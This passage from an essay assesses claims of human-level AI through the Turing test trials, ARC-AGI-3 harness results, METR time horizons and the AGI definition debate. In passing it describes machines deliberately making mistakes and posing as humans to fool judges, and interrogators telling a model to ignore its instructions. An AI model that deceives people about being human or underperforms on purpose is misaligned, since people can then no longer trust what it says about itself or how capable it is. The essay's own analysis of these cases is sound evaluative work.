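LeCun wrongly thought that no amount of text could teach a model that a cup moves with the table it sits on, because nobody writes down anything so obvious. But people constantly write sentences that only make sense if the cup does move with the table, and the models learned the pattern from them. He can still argue that describing a cup's movement is much easier than catching a cup that is about to fall, and the performance of robots in 2025 supports this.

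Marcus's predictions about the models' reliability have held up better than those about their ability. He correctly predicted that they would keep inventing facts, but he underestimated how much people would build on them anyway. His robot cook is the hardest test in the table because it requires most of what these critics say machines lack. The cook has to find things in an unfamiliar kitchen, handle soft and slippery food, notice when something is burning and remember the next day where the salt was. No robot had come close to doing all of this by late 2026.

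## Tests of machines against people

Marcus's robot cook would be easy to judge, because you could put it in an unfamiliar kitchen and see whether it made dinner. Judging whether a machine matches human intelligence is harder, because you have to choose which people to compare it with, on which tasks, how often it must succeed and what help each side may use.

The date when machines matched people at chess depends on which people they played. A program at MIT beat Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI and a weak player, in 1967, but no program beat the world champion until 1997. In other work, reliability matters more than peak performance. A pharmacist who got one prescription in fifty wrong would lose her job, however well she had done in her exams. Most people also work with notes, a calculator and colleagues, so a test that takes these away may be a poor measure of how well somebody would do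 the job.

### Turing's imitation game

In a 1950 paper, Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's typed questions. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the usual modern version, called the Turing test, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person.

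The interrogator can ask about anything, from sonnets to chess, so a machine can't rely on preparing for a fixed list of questions. But a machine can also fail the test by being better than people. In Turing's sample dialogue, the witness takes about half a minute to add 34,957 and 70,764, and gets the answer wrong by 100. The mistake was probably deliberate, because Turing wrote later in the paper that a machine playing the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose.

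Turing predicted that by about 2000, computers with a store of about 10⁹ binary digits would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. This was a forecast, and he didn't say that fooling 30 per cent of people would show that a machine could think. In a BBC radio discussion in 1952, the mathematician Max Newman asked him about a match with no questions barred. Turing thought it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood a chance.

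### The trial at the Royal Society

In June 2014, sixty years after Turing's death, Warwick and his colleague Huma Shah ran a Turing test at the Royal Society in London. According to the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), thirty judges each held five sessions. In each session, they had five minutes to exchange typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, or about two and a half minutes for each. Five programs took part, and each met all thirty judges.

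The winner was Eugene Goostman, a program that Vladimir Veselov, Eugene Demchenko and their team had been developing since 2001. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and ten of the thirty judges, or 33 per cent, took it for a person. The organisers had set the pass mark at more than 30 per cent. Warwick announced that "Alan Turing's Test was passed for the first time on Saturday." He knew others had made such claims before, but said this contest had put no limits on the conversation. He also thought the result was a warning about cybercrime, since criminals could use a program that people mistake for someone they trust.

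The program passed by a single vote, since nine of the thirty judges would not have been enough. According to the blog post *Eugene Goostman has done it again!*, it had already convinced 25 per cent of the judges in 2008 and 29.17 per cent in 2012. Thirty judges are also too few to show whether the program's true success rate was above the pass mark. If ten of the thirty are fooled, the true rate could easily be anywhere between about 20 and 50 per cent.

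Other researchers objected to more than the statistics. The Conversation's *A computer beating humans and passing Turing's test wasn't a fair fight* points out that the machine in Turing's game has to mislead the interrogator as often as a human player does. Warwick instead used a fixed threshold of 30 per cent. Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) summarises the complaint that the character of a foreign child masked the program's odd replies. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* reports that experts, including Imperial professor Murray Shanahan, disputed the claim. Veselov himself did not consider the program a leap forward for AI, according to RUSSOFT's *Did ‘Eugene Goostman’ Pass the Turing Test?* (2014).

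The computer scientist Scott Aaronson tried a version of the program online. When he asked how many legs a camel has, it answered between two and four, perhaps three. He also asked which was bigger, a shoebox or Mount Everest, and it replied that it couldn't choose.

Warwick had a case if he meant only that a machine had done what Turing forecast, fourteen years late. But a program that can't count a camel's legs is not intelligent in any useful sense, so any standard of intelligence it meets is too low.

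### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Jones and Bergen (2025) set a harder test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant took part in eight rounds, four of them as the interrogator. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. An interrogator guessing at random would choose the machine as the person half the time, so a machine had to be chosen about 50 per cent of the time to count as indistinguishable from people.

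The machines included three language models and ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows simple rules to turn people's statements into questions. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that the interrogators were paying attention. They gave two of the language models short instructions in some games and longer ones in others. The short instructions told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and supplied some background, such as recent news. The longer ones added the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, rarely writes more than five words and doesn't know much about the world.

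The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

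The interrogators could usually spot ELIZA, so they weren't just guessing. With its persona, GPT-4.5 beat the real people it competed against by a wide margin in both groups. The result rests on 1,023 games, which is far better evidence than thirty judges can provide. The two trials aren't strictly comparable, but GPT-4.5 *without* a persona would have cleared Warwick's 30 per cent mark while losing nearly two games in three.

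Instructing GPT-4.5 to play a 19-year-old doubled its success rate without giving it any new knowledge or reasoning ability. The chatbot Eugene Goostman also won while posing as a teenager. Jones and Bergen argue that a trick can't be the whole explanation, because the model had to seem more human than an actual person in each game. Goostman's character excused wrong answers, whereas GPT-4.5's persona mainly kept it from sounding like a well-informed assistant.

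The interrogators also asked few of the questions that Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12 per cent. They did best when they said something strange or told the witness to ignore its instructions. Those who judged a witness human because it did not know something were also right unusually often. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems, which is no longer the same as how intelligent it is. I think they are clearly right, because nobody would infer from a score of 73 per cent that GPT-4.5 was more intelligent than the undergraduates.

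*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a later test in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to make imitation harder. The judges were right in 17 of the 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. That is close to chance, but with so few games, their true success rate could still be two in three.

A longer test with determined judges would be more demanding. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass such a test by 2029. Under their rules, each of three judges interviews each candidate for two hours. Even that would test only conversation, and most people who ask about human-level machines want to know what else they can do.

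### Learning an unfamiliar game

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation, designs tests of how efficiently a system learns something new. The Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of 135 simple video games played on a grid of coloured squares. Nobody tells the player the rules, the controls or the aim. The games contain no words or numbers, so training on internet text should be little help. A player has to try actions, work out their effects, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win.

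The score compares the number of actions a machine takes on each level with the number people take. If the human figure is 10 actions and the machine takes 20, the machine gets (10/20)², or 25 per cent. If it takes 100, it gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more because they combine what the player should have learned on earlier ones. Time spent thinking between moves does not affect the score.

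The Foundation tested 486 members of the public, whom it had not chosen for any special skill. *VISTA* (2026) notes that they played in 90-minute sessions, with at most half an hour for a game. Ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. Its claim that humans can solve all of the games therefore means that at least two people finished each one, not that any one person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a low human figure, but this one is plausible because the human standard comes only from players who completed the level.

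The machines' scores also depended on which people they were compared with. At launch in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the comparison was with the second-best of ten players, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25 per cent. By April the Foundation was using roughly the middle player among those who finished, and it listed the same model at 0.50 per cent. Under either standard, the model made very little progress on games that many untrained people could finish.

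In July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent on the same private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the harness, the software that shows the model each position and passes on its moves. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. With the Provider Adapter, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the software summarises a long history. OpenAI built these features for its models in general.

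With the Adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at full effort with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that people widely compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The earlier model had used the Standard harness, so the comparison exaggerated the progress between the two models.

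The Standard harness is fairer when comparing one company's model with another's, because it treats them alike. When comparing machines with people, I think the higher score is the better guide. The human players didn't forget their reasoning after every move, and a test that makes a machine do so partly measures the effect of forgetting. François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests, sensibly ruled out software made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that are available to every customer, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports.

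With the Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The Foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished. This gap would matter under a definition of AGI that requires human-level work at human cost, at least until prices fall.

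A more serious worry is that companies can train models on thousands of imitations of the games, whereas the people tested had never seen such games. The Foundation suspects that this happened, deliberately or not, with its earlier tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used their colour numbering without being told what the numbers meant. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the new games had become public. Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. On one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than the older model. Nobody outside the companies knows how much such practice contributed to Opus 5's score or Astra's.

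ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike ordinary life.

### Exams, and the length of a task

Humanity's Last Exam tests knowledge that almost nobody has. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released it in early 2025, with questions from nearly a thousand specialists in over a hundred subjects. One asks for a translation of a Roman tombstone inscription in Palmyrene script, and another asks how many pairs of tendons a small hummingbird bone supports. The organisers kept only questions that the leading models then got wrong, so the first scores, all below 10 per cent, were low by design. In November 2025 Google reported 37.5 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro without tools, and later models have scored higher.

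No individual could come near these scores, since a person who reads Palmyrene rarely knows about hummingbird tendons. The exam therefore can't show that a machine matches a person. It compares the machine with a different specialist on every question, which is a much harder standard than matching one person. It is also much easier in one way, because each question has a short answer that somebody already knows. Some of those answers are wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that published evidence contradicts the official answer to about 29 per cent of the chemistry and biology questions it examined.

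An exam score is also a poor guide to whether a machine will decline to answer a question rather than get it wrong. The firm Artificial Analysis tests this with AA-Omniscience, which is scored from −100 to +100. In late October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the top score, 54. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) takes this as a sign that even the best models are far from reliable, which may be too harsh. As the index was first designed, a right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point, and declining to answer leaves the score unchanged. A score of 54 could therefore mean 77 right answers and 23 wrong ones in every hundred, or 54 right answers and 46 questions declined. The second machine would be much more trustworthy, because it gave no wrong answers.

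METR, the organisation that tested GPT-4, uses tasks that are closer to real work. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt the same ones. Models tend to succeed at tasks that people finish quickly and fail at those that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. This length is the model's time horizon. It was three and a half minutes for GPT-4, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours.

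The measurement is unreliable beyond sixteen hours, because the collection has too few tasks that take people longer than that. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, the curve can't show where it would start to fail. METR would need longer tasks, and paying skilled people to spend weeks on each one is expensive.

The figure is also easy to misread. A horizon of 16 hours means that the tasks would take a person 16 hours, and the model may finish them much sooner. It also means that the model has only an even chance of success, which wouldn't make it a good employee. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a horizon of about an hour at even odds, but only about 15 minutes if it had to succeed four times out of five. The horizon also depends on which people are timed. METR's testers were skilled but usually new to the particular project, and when METR had outsiders fix problems in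 its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A model that can do two days of a newcomer's work may therefore match only a few hours of work by somebody who knows the job.

In two tests of paid work from the autumn of 2025, the results depended heavily on the tasks. In OpenAI's GDPval, experienced professionals compared a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which was which, and rated the best model's work as good or better nearly half the time. In the Remote Labor Index, which used 240 complete freelance projects such as animated videos and architectural plans, the best system produced acceptable work for 2.5 per cent of them. GDPval's tasks were fairly self-contained and had clear instructions, while many of the freelance projects needed several kinds of software and hours of checking. The models in both tests are now well out of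 date. According to EconoTimes' report on Astra's two scores (2026), OpenAI published no GDPval result for the model, so its success at the games does not settle whether it meets the company's own definition of AGI, which is about economically valuable work.

### Research as a test

All these tests define success exactly, at least for the examiner. Researchers often have to decide for themselves what counts as success, and so did the agents in the trial by Kirgis and colleagues. Their two questions were about the personas that language models adopt and about detecting when a model's new data differ from the expected data. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, extra computers for experiments and full internet access.

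The researchers who set the questions scored the two resulting papers 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with sensible ideas, close to the researchers' own, but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on its approach after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents could send drafts to other AI systems for review, and these found many of the faults that the human judges later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to start again. So the machines were better at recognising weak research than at avoiding it, although the reviewers never saw a good paper and might have rejected one too.

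Before the trial, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their collaborators what they expected. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about the engineering wrongly thought the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents repaired broken computers and ran hundreds of experiments without help, which alone would have been remarkable a year or two earlier.

This is the most direct evidence in this section that skilled people can do something important that machines in mid-2026 could not. But nobody gave other researchers the same questions and six days for comparison, and good conferences reject most of the papers that people submit. The judges also knew that machines had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. I doubt that this explains scores of 1 and 2, especially as a repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions produced nearly all the same failures.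 It is not yet known whether Astra or later models would fail in the same way, and Kirgis and colleagues plan more trials with newer models.

The results also fit with the machines' success at famous mathematical problems. A conjecture has a clear criterion of success, and a program can check each step of a formal proof. The agents had no similar way to check how well they had answered an open-ended question.

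### Has human-level intelligence already arrived?

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues answered yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" we have "artificial systems that are generally intelligent." The four, who include philosophers, computer scientists and linguists, work or worked at San Diego, where the Turing test experiment also took place. Leon Bergen, one of the four, is not the Benjamin Bergen who ran that experiment.

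Chen and colleagues point out that we assume people have general intelligence, although nobody is good at everything and some people are much more able than others. They conclude that general intelligence can't require mastery of every subject or freedom from error. In their view, we credit people with it because they can do many kinds of things reasonably well, and language models can now do that too. They also criticise sceptics who respond to each success by predicting failure at the next task. If a hypothesis is revised after every failed prediction, it can never be proved wrong, and we learn little from it.

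This is a good answer to anyone who points to a single failure, since some intelligent person probably shares it. It is a weaker answer to a combination of failures. Many people are poor at geometry, and a few can't form lasting memories, but an employer would want to know how a worker with all of a machine's weaknesses would cope.

Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replies that success on benchmarks doesn't establish general intelligence, because benchmarks test particular abilities under controlled conditions. He also accuses people of redefining AGI so that machines qualify. Each side says the other has changed the standard, and both have a point. People used to treat the Turing test as a very demanding standard, and many lost interest once machines began to pass it. But the older definitions of AGI that Marcus defends required much more breadth than any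 set of exam results can show.

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a different objection, that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence", which has come to mean something more specific. A bright teenager has general intelligence, but nobody would say that she could do essentially any industrial or military job that needs a human mind, as Gubrud's definition of AGI requires.

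This disagreement is partly about facts. Marcus thinks that models do well on tasks like those they have practised and badly on others, while Chen and colleagues think that the models' abilities carry over to new problems. More tests could settle this, provided that the companies can't train for them. ARC-AGI-3 was meant to be such a test. In March, a month after the *Nature* article, the generation of models that the article had called generally intelligent scored below 1 per cent on it. The Standard harness may explain part of that failure, but probably not all of it, since improved settings raised the later GPT-5.6 Sol only from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games. By September Astra had largely removed the objection based on these low scores. Sceptics who relied on it now need another reason, and the research trial is the best one available.

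The rest of the disagreement is about how to define AGI, which no experiment will settle. Henry Molaison, an American who had brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953, could hardly form any lasting new memories afterwards. He scored above average on intelligence tests, followed conversations and did crosswords, but he couldn't live alone or hold an ordinary job. Most people would say that his intelligence was at a human level and that he couldn't do most people's work. Someone like Chen can say the same two things about a language model that doesn't learn from one day's work to the next. Someone who defines AGI as a worker who can replace a professional needs only the second to conclude that the model isn't AGI.

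Chollet's definition falls between these, since he asks whether a system can learn any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person. The test is therefore how it handles something new. Being able to answer questions on law and chemistry isn't enough, because a model may have needed far more text to learn them than any student reads. Molaison would do badly by this standard in most subjects, although he could still learn some manual skills without remembering the lessons.

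I think the machines of late 2026 meet the standard of Chen and colleagues, at least for intellectual work done in text. They don't yet meet the standard of a professional who can work unsupervised, because nobody has shown that they can do this across most desk work. The employment test, which the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005 to replace the Turing test, would check this directly by requiring machines to do the jobs that people do for pay. A fair version would take a random sample of desk jobs, give the machine and a newly hired person the same training and tools, and compare their work after a year.
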